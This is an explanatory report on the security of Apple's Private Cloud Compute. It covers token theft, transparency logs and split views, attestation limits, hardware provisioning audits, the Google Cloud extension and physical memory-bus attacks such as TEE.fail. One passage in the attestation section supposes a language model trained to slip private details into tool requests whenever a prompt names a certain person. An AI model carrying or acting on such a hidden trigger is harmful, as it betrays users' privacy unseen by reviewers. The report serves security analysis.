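Apple reacted more strongly to an attack by Zhou and colleagues, who stole the tokens from one Mac and used them on another. The attack requires malicious software on the victim's Mac, and the victim normally has to click "Allow" on a macOS prompt before the software can read the stored tokens. To test the attack, the researchers used one of their own Macs so heavily that Apple refused to issue it new eligibility tokens or one-time tokens. After they copied in tokens from a second Mac, the blocked Mac could use PCC again. The usage counted against the second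 Mac, which lost access once its allowance ran out.

The victim could not cancel the stolen tokens, and Apple could not trace the thief because the relay and the blind signatures hide every user's identity, including a thief's. Zhou and colleagues argue that tokens should be cryptographically tied to their rightful user. To preserve anonymity, a device would then have to prove that a token belongs to it without revealing which device it is.

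The theft does not expose the victim's prompts, but it could help somebody who had also broken into Apple's data centre. Because the gateway can see one-time tokens, an attacker who controlled it and had stolen the victim's unused tokens could recognise the victim's requests and send them to a compromised node whenever one was on the device's list. Neither research team tested such an attack, and malware on the victim's Mac could often read the same text more easily.

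Apple confirmed the theft, assigned it a CVE number and paid a reward. In macOS 26.2, it moved the tokens to a part of the Mac's password store that only programs with special permission from Apple can read. Zhou and colleagues reported that attackers might still get the tokens by bypassing the permission check, searching the computer's memory or analysing its network traffic. Apple confirmed this, and the researchers wrote in April 2026 that the company was working on further patches.

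## What publishing the server software proves

Spreading requests over thousands of nodes does not protect users if Apple installs the same harmful release on all of them, such as one that saves every prompt containing a particular journalist's name. To guard against this, Apple publishes its server software, and users' devices send requests only to nodes running the published software.

### From a build to an encrypted request

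A new release goes through six steps before it can read anyone's request:

1. Apple compiles the source code into binaries, the machine code that a processor runs, and hashes the components.
2. Apple signs a ticket that lists the hashes. The tickets differ from node to node because Apple approves software for each node separately. According to the guide's contents list, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, the system converts tickets to a standard form, presumably so that every node running the release gives the same result.
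3. Apple adds the release's measurements to the transparency log.
4. A node starts up with the release. Its hardware signs an attestation containing the measurements and a public key for encrypting requests to that node.
5. A user's device checks the certificate for the node's hardware key, the signature on the attestation, and whether the measurements match a release in the log.
6. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request key to the node's public key. If anything fails, it sends that node nothing it can decrypt.

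The signature in step 4 has to cover the public key as well as the measurements. Otherwise an attacker could copy an honest node's attestation, attach a different key and receive requests meant for the honest node.

Website certificates work in a similar way. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs that let anyone notice a suspicious certificate. They expect browsers to eventually reject certificates that aren't in a log, which would force the companies issuing certificates to log all of them. PCC already applies this rule to server software, so Apple cannot have ordinary devices send requests to a release that saves prompts unless it publicly lists that release's measurements. But a measurement is only a hash, and nobody can work out from it what the software does.

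### Proofs on a four-entry log

A transparency log offers two kinds of proof, as the transparency.dev project explains. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. With these proofs, a device can check an entry without downloading the whole log.

Apple's log has its own protocol, which the company compares to the one behind contact verification in iMessage. The standard method is easiest to see with four releases, A, B, C and D. The log's operator hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Finally, it hashes ab and cd together to get a single hash called the root, which it signs:

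```
             root
           /      \
         ab        cd
        /  \      /  \
       a    b    c    d
```

Suppose a node attests that it is running release C. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the device two hashes, d and ab. The device hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the signed root, C is in the log. To pass off an unlisted release as an entry, the operator would have to find different data that hashes to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Even for a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

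For a consistency proof, suppose a researcher saved the root when the log held only A, B and C. That root was the hash of ab and c. After Apple adds D, the operator sends the researcher ab, c and d. The researcher checks that combining ab with c gives the old root, and that combining c with d, then ab with the result, gives the new root. If Apple had replaced B in the meantime, ab would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

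To catch a change like this, somebody must have kept an old root and must check it against the new one.

### Who watches the log

The operator supplies the roots for both proofs, so it still has one way to cheat, called a split view. Apple could show researchers a log whose fourth entry is D, and show one user's device a log whose fourth entry is X, a release that copies prompts. Both logs extend the same first three entries, so each would pass every check described above. The device would accept a node running X, and the researchers would never learn that X existed.

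People can expose a split view by comparing the signed roots they receive. Two different roots for a four-entry log, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated. Apple forbids operators of website-certificate logs in its programme from showing conflicting versions to different parties.

Another defence uses witnesses, which are independent organisations that check each new root against the last one they saw and then sign it. If devices required those signatures, Apple would have to show X to the witnesses before any device would accept it. When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked Apple to add witness signatures.

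Apple runs PCC's log itself, and its announcements name no outside organisation that monitors the log or signs its roots. Anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency using Apple's tools. A researcher who did this regularly would be acting as a monitor, but only of the version of the log that Apple chose to show them.

The protections for users' identities make it harder to target a particular user with a split view. If devices fetch their proofs through the same anonymous route they use for requests, Apple doesn't know which device is fetching a proof and cannot show a false log to one journalist alone. It could show the false log to a tenth of all devices, but it would risk including somebody who compares roots.

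Dittmar and colleagues point out that users can also review transparency records on their devices to check what software PCC is running. If a user's records listed a release that was missing from a researcher's copy of the log, the mismatch would reveal the split view. But someone would have to compare the two, and Apple also wrote the software that produces the records.

### How one node vouches for another

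When PCC Agent calls tools on other nodes, the first node checks their attestations on behalf of the user's device. Apple's guide calls this "transitive trust". The device can rely on the first node's checks because it has already confirmed that the node runs a listed release, which contains the code for checking other nodes.

This saves a good deal of work. *Careful Whisper* (2025), which covers networks of attested machines in general, notes that if every machine checks every other one directly, the number of checks grows with the square of the network's size. A network of 100 machines would need 9,900 checks. It proposes a protocol in which machines pass on the results of their checks, so that under ideal conditions the work grows only in proportion to the number of machines. In PCC, the phone also doesn't have to follow a request from node to node while the user waits.

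The arrangement makes the checking code more important. An attacker who takes over one node can forward its requests to a machine that would fail attestation, but already has those requests. A bug in the checking code could do more damage, because every honest node running that release might then accept machines that a phone would have rejected. Outsiders can study this code because the source that Apple published in 2024 includes CloudAttestation, which builds and validates nodes' attestations.

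### What outsiders can examine

In 2024, Apple promised to publish the binaries of the operating system, applications and all other relevant executables for every release that handles real requests. Researchers can hash these files and compare the results with the log. For the first time on any Apple platform, the release images also include unencrypted copies of the start-up software and the Secure Enclave's operating system.

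Apple says it will publish the binaries within 90 days of adding the release to the log, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The delay probably gives Apple time to fix flaws in code that PCC shares with iPhones and Macs before attackers can study it. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, published by Mohammad Husain and Viet Nguyen in November 2026, reports that this commitment was still in Apple's guide that year.

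If Apple logged a release on 1 March, the release could start handling requests that day and stay unpublished until 30 May. Apple might have replaced it by then, leaving outsiders to study software that no longer ran anywhere. The log still helps, because Apple cannot later publish a cleaned-up version without changing the hash. A harmful release could therefore do damage before anyone outside Apple could read it, but it would leave permanent evidence. According to Apple's bounty guidelines, PCC's server software also has no beta releases, so outsiders do not get the early look that public testing gives them at new iPhone software.

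Reading machine code is slow, and Apple helps by publishing the source code for some components. The 2024 release included CloudAttestation, the log filter splunkloggingd, the program that enforces the log check on users' devices, and the research tools. The licence allows only limited use, such as security research. The index Ecosyste.ms recorded an update to the code on 11 April 2025, about six months after the first release.

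Apple also offers the Virtual Research Environment, which runs a PCC node as a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple had to adapt the start-up process and the core of the operating system for this, but says that everything above them runs as it does on a real node. Researchers can send requests to the virtual node, pause its programs with a debugger, or change its software. The 2026 guide also describes how to replace PCC's applications with stand-ins that the researcher controls, to test how the rest of the system reacts to unusual behaviour.

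The language models in this environment are demonstration models. A researcher can use them to check whether the surrounding software deletes a prompt after answering it, but not to learn how Apple's production model behaves.

The rewards for finding flaws depend on what the researcher can demonstrate:

| Demonstrated attack | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code with any permissions through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
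| Remote access to a user's request data, or to sensitive information about the requests | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code from a privileged position in the network | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

These amounts had not changed by October 2026, according to Apple's list of rewards. In 2024 Apple called them comparable to its rewards for iOS, but the top reward for an iPhone attack is now $2 million.

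For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple promised in June 2026 to publish all binaries and provide public research tools. Through the bounty programme, it also promised access to live nodes in a research mode, which the original system does not offer. That would let researchers test real hardware instead of a simulation. Apple said it would give details later in the year, but the next post on its security blog, on 15 September, was about verified photographs.

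### What outsiders still lack

Researchers cannot confirm that Apple's published source code is the code it used to build its server software. This would require a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets a byte-for-byte identical binary. A researcher could then read the source, compile it, and compare the binary's hash with the one in the log.

Dittmar and colleagues reported in 2026 that PCC had no reproducible builds. They also found that Apple removes symbols from the binaries. Symbols are the names that programmers give to functions and variables. A function called "deleteRequestData" in the source might appear in the binary only as a memory address, so a researcher would have to work out its purpose from its machine instructions. Husain and Nguyen still listed the lack of reproducible builds as a problem in November 2026. The contents list of Apple's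 2026 guide has entries for source code and for inspecting releases, but none for reproducing a build, and nothing indicates that Apple has changed its practice.

The missing builds weaken the link between the source code and the published binary, but not the link between the published binary and the running one. A researcher who works from machine code can still study exactly what the log lists. The missing builds matter most to people who rely on the source code, which is much easier to read, because Apple could publish a harmless function and compile a different one.

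Even a perfect match would leave questions open. In the test described earlier, the live service accepted a token with an invalid signature. The published source contained the right check, but a setting had turned it off. Models raise a harder problem because, as Husain and Nguyen note, a model's weights can produce complicated behaviour that leaves no trace in the program's logic. For example, somebody could train a model to include private details in its requests to outside tools whenever a prompt mentioned a certain name. A reviewer would find no line of code that did this, because the behaviour would be stored in the model's billions of weights.

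### What attestation leaves unproved

Apple's promise of verifiable transparency combines three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that a node is running the software in the log. Attestation supports this directly if the hardware key is genuine and the measurements cover everything that matters. CVE-2026-20685, the start-up flaw found by Sentry, showed that the measurements can miss something that matters.

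The claim that outsiders can inspect the software is a separate one. The evidence is the published binaries, the research environment and the source code. The claim holds only to the extent that Apple publishes these in time and researchers can understand them.

Users care most about the claim that the software behaves as Apple promises, for instance by deleting prompts. Attestation cannot establish this. Husain and Nguyen put the device's decision into a formula. If B is a server program, m(B) its measurement and L the set of measurements in the log, the device accepts B when

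A(B) = (the attestation of m(B) is valid) and (m(B) is in L).

The formula doesn't cover what B does with a prompt. If Φ(B) means that B deletes prompts, somebody has to examine B to find out whether Φ(B) is true, and the device doesn't do that. The problem is much older than PCC. Haldar, Chandra and Franz wrote in 2004 that cryptography "is not suitable for certifying behavior", in a passage that Husain and Nguyen quote.

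### Two programs that pass the same checks

Husain and Nguyen built a demonstration of this gap around Apple Reference Image, a feature announced in September 2026 that is meant to prove that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone uploads the raw sensor data to PCC, which checks the camera's signature and turns the data into a JPEG. The node has to see the picture to do this.

The experiment used an imitation of PCC, written in Python and running on ordinary computers. It did not use Apple's servers or the research environment. One program resized a photograph, returned it and kept nothing. A second program returned the same photograph but also saved some information about it. The researchers entered both programs' measurements in a signed log and had a simulated device check the attestations and the log before accepting a picture.

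Both programs passed the simulated device's checks for all 27 test photographs, and the JPEGs they returned were byte-for-byte identical. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the device rejected it, so the checks were working.

The second program shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, fed it to a small neural network, and saved the gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust the network's weights during training. For a neuron in the first layer, the gradient for each weight equals the corresponding input value multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias. If three input values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the bias gradient is 0.4, the weight gradients are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.36. Dividing these by 0.4 gives back the original values.

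Anyone holding both gradients could therefore rebuild the small picture almost perfectly. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006, which came from rounding. A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, which take up 48 KB at four bytes each, about what the program kept for each photograph.

The extra work was hard to notice from outside. In five runs of the main test, the second program's median response time was 0 to 2.1 milliseconds longer than the first's. In a separate test with larger files, processing a 94.4 MB photograph and saving the gradient took 1,707 milliseconds, compared with 1,650 for processing alone.

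The argument doesn't depend on the gradient demonstration, because a program that can read a picture could instead save a small copy. Exact reconstruction from the gradient works only with one photograph at a time and a suitable first layer, and it recovers the shrunken picture, not the original. Husain and Nguyen say they have no evidence of Apple training models on these photographs.

### Could PCC catch or block such a program?

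The simulated device in the experiment checked only measurements and the log, and nobody examined the programs. In PCC, Apple would have to publish the second program's binary. A researcher could run it in the virtual environment, send it a photograph and watch for files it wrote afterwards. Code that trains a network would also look odd in a program that is supposed to develop pictures. Such a review could well catch a crude version of the second program, although perhaps only after 90 days.

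PCC also restricts what a program can do with the data it keeps. The second program wrote its gradients to an ordinary disk, whereas a PCC node loses the keys to its writable disk at every reboot. To be useful to Apple, the gradients would have to leave the node before a reboot, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance may leave. It would be difficult to fit an unexplained 48 KB per photograph into error counts or response times.

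These limits protect pictures better than text, because a page of writing takes up only a few kilobytes. A release that reported only whether a prompt contained a certain name would need to send a single bit, which Apple could hide in a harmless-looking metric. Some information also leaves PCC by design. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice for the photograph feature states that PCC sends sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple.

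Apple could also loosen these limits in a new release, and the public would learn of the change only if someone noticed it in the published binaries.

Husain and Nguyen recommend stricter rules for the photograph feature. They would forbid the program from computing or keeping gradients or other unnecessary information about a picture, and would give it only temporary memory. Storage and outbound connections would be off unless the program clearly needed them and an independent party had audited them. These rules would make a reviewer's job easier, because checking that a program cannot store or send data is usually simpler than checking everything it might do with the data.

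### How much inspection has taken place

Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers access to its research tools before releasing them publicly in October 2024. The announcement did not name these reviewers or include any of their findings, so it gives little evidence of how thorough they were.

Most of the detailed public research, including work by Dittmar and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, examines peripheral parts of the system. Sentry's work is the clearest example of someone using Apple's tools to find a serious flaw in the server software. It is good evidence that outsiders can use those tools productively, but it concerned only one start-up program. None of these studies covers a complete server release.

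Apple (2026) has also published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young for the year to 30 April 2026. The firm examined Apple's statement about its controls over the PCC Provisioning System, which is different from analysing how the node software treats prompts. Researchers may have examined more of PCC in private and reported flaws directly to Apple, but users cannot judge unpublished work.

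AI models are now making this sort of research easier, because they can help find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Apple has also received a surge of AI-generated reports. In June 2026 it capped submissions through its security portal and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, according to *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* (Mendes, 2026). Researchers who want to send more must ask for a higher quota. The cap may help Apple's staff get to serious reports sooner, but it could delay a researcher who finds several real flaws in one release.

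Any review also goes out of date when Apple changes the software. Researchers can concentrate on what changed since the previous release, which is much quicker than starting again, but somebody has to keep doing this for as long as PCC runs.

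## Who vouches for the hardware

Reviewing a release protects users only if a real PCC node runs it. An ordinary laptop can hold a private key and sign any measurement in the log, whatever software it is running. So before a phone sends a request, it needs evidence that the key behind the attestation is locked inside a genuine chip. A certificate from the chip's maker provides that evidence, and every software check depends on it.

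*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper about auditing AI models confidentially, describes how to verify that a server processor is genuine. During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key and a matching public key. The maker then publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Apple does much the same for its own nodes, whose private keys stay in the Secure Enclave.

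Suppose somebody creates a key on a laptop and obtains a valid certificate for it. The laptop signs an attestation containing the measurements of a release in the log. The certificate, signature and log entry all pass the phone's checks, so the phone encrypts the hospital letter to the laptop, which can save a copy. The checks miss this because a signature proves which key produced it, but not whether that key is stored in a chip or in a file.

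An attacker could get this far by copying the key out of a genuine chip or by getting the maker to certify a false one. Apple's provisioning process, which admits new servers to the fleet, guards against false certificates and against tampering on the way to the data centre.

### How a server gets its certificate

Apple outlined the process in its 2024 announcement:

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each node's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
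2. Apple seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple inspects it again before it can join the fleet.
4. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company watches.
5. Apple issues a certificate for the node's key. Users' devices refuse to send data to a node without a valid one.

The images give Apple a record of what the server should contain. If somebody opened the case during shipping to add a small chip to the circuit board, the tamper switch should be triggered, and the server would no longer match its images.

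Apple issues the certificates in signing ceremonies, which are formal procedures that follow a fixed script. It keeps the signing keys in offline hardware security modules, which are devices built to store keys. According to Apple, people from three separate teams must take part before the modules can sign anything. One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, so a software toolkit does most of the checking. Each node must pass five checks, and the toolkit also compares the software measurements the node reports with those in the transparency log.

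Under these rules, neither a dishonest engineer acting alone nor a hacker with one engineer's password can certify a laptop. The toolkit also checks for certificates that the modules issued outside a ceremony, so a secret signing session should be discovered at the next official ceremony.

### What the outside audit covers

Outside researchers can run PCC's software on a Mac, but they cannot watch Apple certify a server. The main independent evidence for that step is the accounting firm's audit of Apple's provisioning controls. Apple publishes a new audit report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The earliest report goes back to 31 July 2024, before PCC opened to the public.

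The auditors judged that the controls over provisioning were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. They gave reasonable assurance, which in accounting means a high level of confidence, not a guarantee.

The audit leaves out several things that a user might expect it to cover:

- The auditors did not evaluate Apple's AI services and gave no opinion on them.
- They did not examine physical security at three colocation companies, which rent out space in shared data centres and control who enters the building. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year.
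- They used the accounting profession's criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The same standard has separate criteria for privacy, which were not part of the examination.
- The period ended before PCC came to Google Cloud in June 2026, so the findings apply only to Apple's own servers.

The auditors did not check whether the colocation companies' guards, locks and cameras worked as Apple assumes. This matters because physical access is one of the few ways to attack a node that has already passed its checks. Apple's seals and tamper switches still protect the servers in those companies' buildings.

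An audit like this is good at finding skipped steps, missing records and employees with more access than they should have. It is less suited to finding deception by Apple's leadership, because Apple supplies the records the auditors examine.

### One company on both sides of the check

The commenter mike_hearn raised this problem on Hacker News in October 2024, in remarks that Michael Tsai's blog reproduced at length. The commenter argued that every attestation relies on a certificate stating that a particular key was created inside a particular processor, and that outsiders have no good way to verify this. Anyone who can forge that statement can pass off any machine as a genuine node, and nobody can detect the forgery remotely.

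Conventional confidential computing has the same weakness, but mike_hearn argues that it does less harm there because different companies make and run the processors. A cloud operator holds customers' data but cannot certify a fake machine without Intel's signing keys. Intel has those keys but doesn't run the workloads, so it has no data to steal. It also usually doesn't know which processor a given customer's data is on, and it cannot intercept that customer's connection.

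When PCC runs on Apple silicon, Apple designs the chips, certifies them and operates the service. It could create a key outside the manufacturing process and certify it as belonging to a PCC node. mike_hearn says this is enough "to dismantle the entire architecture".

Apple's provisioning process is meant to make it hard to certify a false node. Apple would have to involve or deceive members of three teams and the outside observer, and leave no trace that the auditors might find. Target diffusion also limits the requests one false node would receive, so Apple would need many false nodes, or would also have to rig the load balancer, to be sure of catching a particular person's requests.

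mike_hearn accepts that these safeguards would help in many situations, and credits Apple with doing about as well as it can within the constraint. The objection is that they work against Apple itself only if employees become whistleblowers when they receive "a sufficiently powerful order", or if the auditor is willing and able to shut the service down. Nearly everyone in the ceremony works for Apple, and Apple hired the auditors.

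The safeguards are strong against a rogue employee or a thief, and they would make a secret operation by the whole company riskier, since each extra participant could reveal it. But because the safeguards are organisational, a user who can check mathematically that a certificate comes from Apple must still rely on Apple's word and an audit to believe that it describes a real chip.

Outsiders also lack the figures for even a rough check. If Apple published the number of servers it had installed and a full list of certificates, they might notice an extra thousand certificates.

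### Other companies' chips on Google Cloud

When Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, it gave up making all the hardware itself. The new nodes combine parts from three other companies:

| Part | Maker | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) | Intel | Runs the service in an isolated, encrypted part of memory and signs a report of the software there |
| Blackwell graphics processor (GPU) with Confidential Computing | NVIDIA | Does the model's arithmetic and signs its own report |
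| Titan | Google | Checks that the machine itself has started up correctly |

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into virtual machines, which are simulated computers for different customers. The software that manages them, called the host, can normally read everything inside them. TDX creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the host never has.

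If the hospital letter goes to one of these nodes, it arrives in a confidential virtual machine and then crosses to the GPU over an encrypted connection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this kind of hardware protects the prompt, the model's intermediate results, the generated text and the model's weights, on both processors and on the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestations from Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware have passed.

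In ordinary confidential computing, customers check their own virtual machine, treat the host as hostile, and rely on encryption to keep it out. Apple considers this insufficient because side channels may still reveal secrets to a hostile host. A side channel is an indirect sign of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or which areas of memory it uses.

Apple therefore treats the host as part of the trusted computing base, along with the firmware (the software that controls individual hardware components). The bans on hidden software and administrator access apply to the host too, so Google's engineers should have no remote shell on these machines. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's account of the project, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the two companies developed an open-source host for this purpose. This would let researchers read the software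 that sits between Google's staff and the confidential virtual machine.

Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who used a malformed request to take over the program that reads requests would still not have the keys.

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, placed these measures on a four-level scale at a conference in June 2026. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), level 0 relies on company policies, level 1 adds software that outsiders can audit, and level 2 adds transparency, anonymous access and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defences against advanced side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Those defences matter more on Google Cloud because Apple no longer controls the factory or the building.

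### A hardware list and a second signature

Apple added two protections against fake or altered machines. One is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. If somebody swapped a server during delivery, the replacement would not be in the ledger, even if its Intel processor was genuine. Apple calls the ledger "cryptographically verifiable" but does not say whether outsiders can read it. If they can't, it mainly protects Apple against bad suppliers and does less to protect users against Apple.

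The other protection requires at least two roots of trust, from independent companies, for the software attestation of every component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. Apple has not published a list of these components or said which two companies cover each one. For the main processor, Intel and Google would be the natural pair.

This partly answers mike_hearn. Apple cannot certify a fake Intel processor, and Intel cannot produce a signature from Google's Titan. If both signatures are necessary, an attacker would have to corrupt or deceive two companies to create a fake node, and would also have to get past the ledger.

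*Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is not specifically about PCC, proposes pairing the processor maker's certificate with one from the cloud provider showing that the machine is in the provider's data centre. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That seems reasonable for a company stealing data for its own purposes, but it is less convincing if a government orders the tampering and keeps it secret.

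Using more companies also adds points of failure. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that users must now trust more vendors, firmware, attestation systems and supply chains. A second signature makes it harder to forge a node but doesn't protect against a security flaw in a genuine one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its root of trust and a separate 1% chance of shipping a flaw that leaks user data. With one company, the yearly chances of a false node and of a leak are each 1%. If a false node requires two independent failures, its chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if four companies each supply something that could leak data, the chance of at least one leak rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

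Apple tries to keep the second number low with isolation and published software, so that a flaw in one part need not expose a user's request. The first number depends on the failures being independent, but one physical attack, described below, undermines both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation.

Attestation of new hardware can also have gaps. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined servers in which several Blackwell GPUs share a fast network. A customer could verify Intel's report, the GPUs' confidential mode and the network's general health, but not the program that manages the network, its settings or its routing tables. The study did not test PCC, and Apple's attested host may cover these parts. PCC on Google Cloud uses Blackwell GPUs, so researchers could reasonably check this when Apple gives them access.

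The second root makes it harder for Apple to fake hardware but doesn't reduce its control over the software. Apple still approves all PCC software, maintains the ledger and writes the code on users' devices that determines which attestations they accept.

### Whether the promised protections have arrived

Apple did not list the protections that were still missing when the summer preview of PCC on Google Cloud began. The summer has passed, and Apple does not appear to have announced that the full set is in place, though it may have finished the work without saying so.

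Apple also promised to update its security guide later in the year. The guide's contents list from 7 July, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, has no entry for Google Cloud. The front page changed again on 14 August, which ConductAtlas classed as a minor revision. That version was still current at the last capture on 21 October. ConductAtlas tracks only the front page, so it could have missed a change elsewhere, but there is no sign so far of the promised chapter.

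The service is already handling requests. NVIDIA said in June that PCC was using its GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside the new ones. It also reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had reserved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of requests Google's data centers handle.

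The two-root claim currently rests on a sentence in a blog post and is hard to assess without the missing guide. The guide would presumably cover which companies vouch for each component, what the phone checks, and what happens if one signature is missing.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Everything so far assumes that a genuine chip keeps its key secret. In 2025, several research teams showed that a person with physical access to a server can break that assumption cheaply.

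Three of the attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only against servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, which the latest Intel and AMD confidential computing systems use.

For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack equipment for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and defenders of confidential computing often argued that such attacks needed a specialised laboratory. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

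The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a server whose software was up to date and in good standing. With that key, they could sign false TDX reports on any computer. The laptop from the beginning of this section could therefore present a genuine certificate that Intel had issued for a real chip.

NVIDIA's protection failed as a result. Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine, and the researchers could forge that machine's report. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, they ran a language model's user interface with no hardware protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

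### Why an update cannot fix it

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to a decision to make the processors' memory encryption deterministic. If the processor stores the same value at the same address twice, it writes the same ciphertext both times. An observer cannot read the value directly but can see when it repeats, and these patterns can eventually reveal a secret.

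An earlier Intel system for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the feature in its server chips so that they could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The encryption is built into the processor, and Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change it, so only new chips will solve the problem. The researchers call for more work on how to encrypt that much memory without the weakness.

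Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind out of scope, as their products do not promise to stop someone with physical access to the memory. Neither company plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Their position is consistent with their documentation, which leaves physical security to the data centre operator. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, and they still have to trust it to prevent physical attacks.

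### Which of these results affect PCC

TEE.fail is the most relevant, because PCC on Google Cloud depends on both TDX and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing. But the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke differ from PCC in important ways. Several were blockchain services that accepted machines with a valid attestation from almost anywhere, so a participant could attack a server at home.

PCC's servers on Google Cloud are in guarded buildings, which both Chuang and colleagues and *TEE Anchor* regard as a real obstacle to attackers. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that customers accept only specific processors they know are in secure places, and Apple's hardware ledger could serve as a list of those processors. If the phone or another part of PCC enforces that list, a key stolen from a processor outside the fleet would be useless.

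Attesting the host also defends against TEE.fail, which requires control of the operating system. A server running an altered host should fail the checks that begin with Titan. Because there is a second root of trust, a forger with an Intel key would also need a valid signature from another company.

These defences are much weaker against Google itself, or against a group of Google employees with enough access, because Google holds the servers and also makes Titan. If Intel and Google are the two roots for the main processor, Google could in principle extract Intel's key from one of its own machines and supply the other signature itself, producing both signatures without Intel's cooperation. Nobody has demonstrated this against PCC, and Apple's undisclosed choice of roots, or some other check, may prevent it. But the earlier figure of one in 10,000 is based on the assumption that breaking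 one root does not help with the other, and that assumption is weaker when the operator has the machines in its own building.

None of the three attacks targeted Apple silicon. Macs with Apple silicon have their memory in the same package as the processor, so they have no removable module where somebody could attach such a device. PCC's original nodes probably share that design. The design makes this kind of attack harder, but it doesn't show that Apple's chips would withstand a determined physical attack. Fewer researchers have been able to try one, because Apple does not sell PCC nodes.

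*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. Locks, guards and tamper switches would not have stopped it, because it needed no physical access. Apple does not name AMD among its suppliers for PCC, so the result does not affect the service directly. However, a comparable flaw in Intel's chips would leave PCC on Google Cloud relying on its second root of trust and its hardware ledger.

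## Other companies' inference services with similar claims

In 2025, Google and Meta both announced services that resemble PCC. Like Apple, they want people to send private material to servers that the company runs. Both services use AMD processors, so the flaw in AMD's older chips would matter to them if any of their servers use those chips.

Some years earlier, Amazon made a narrower claim about its Nitro cloud servers, which run networking, storage and management on separate Amazon-designed cards and leave the main processor to the customer. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to these servers or read customer data in their memory, and it added that promise to its service terms in 2023. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design the same year and found no gap that would undermine the claim.

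Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), administrators cannot reach user data even in an emergency. AMD processors handle incoming requests, and the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages and suggest replies without Meta reading them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets requirements similar to Apple's, including non-targetability and stateless processing. In May 2026 Meta extended the system to whole conversations with its AI assistant, in a feature called Incognito Chat, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

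Confer is a chatbot service from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messaging app. It began with open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to LLMBase's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike brings encryption technology to Meta AI*, Marlinspike is also working with Meta to apply Confer's technology to closed models.

| | PCC (Apple's own servers) | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing | Confer | Amazon Nitro |
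|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the hardware that signs attestations? | Apple | AMD and Google | AMD and NVIDIA | NVIDIA and the processor's maker | Amazon |
| Who runs the log? | Apple | Google | Cloudflare | Unclear; Confer signs its releases | No public log |
| What can outsiders examine? | Binaries and some source code | Hashes; invited auditors see more | Binaries, if Meta accepts them as researchers | Source code with a reproducible build | Neither binaries nor source for Amazon's own software |
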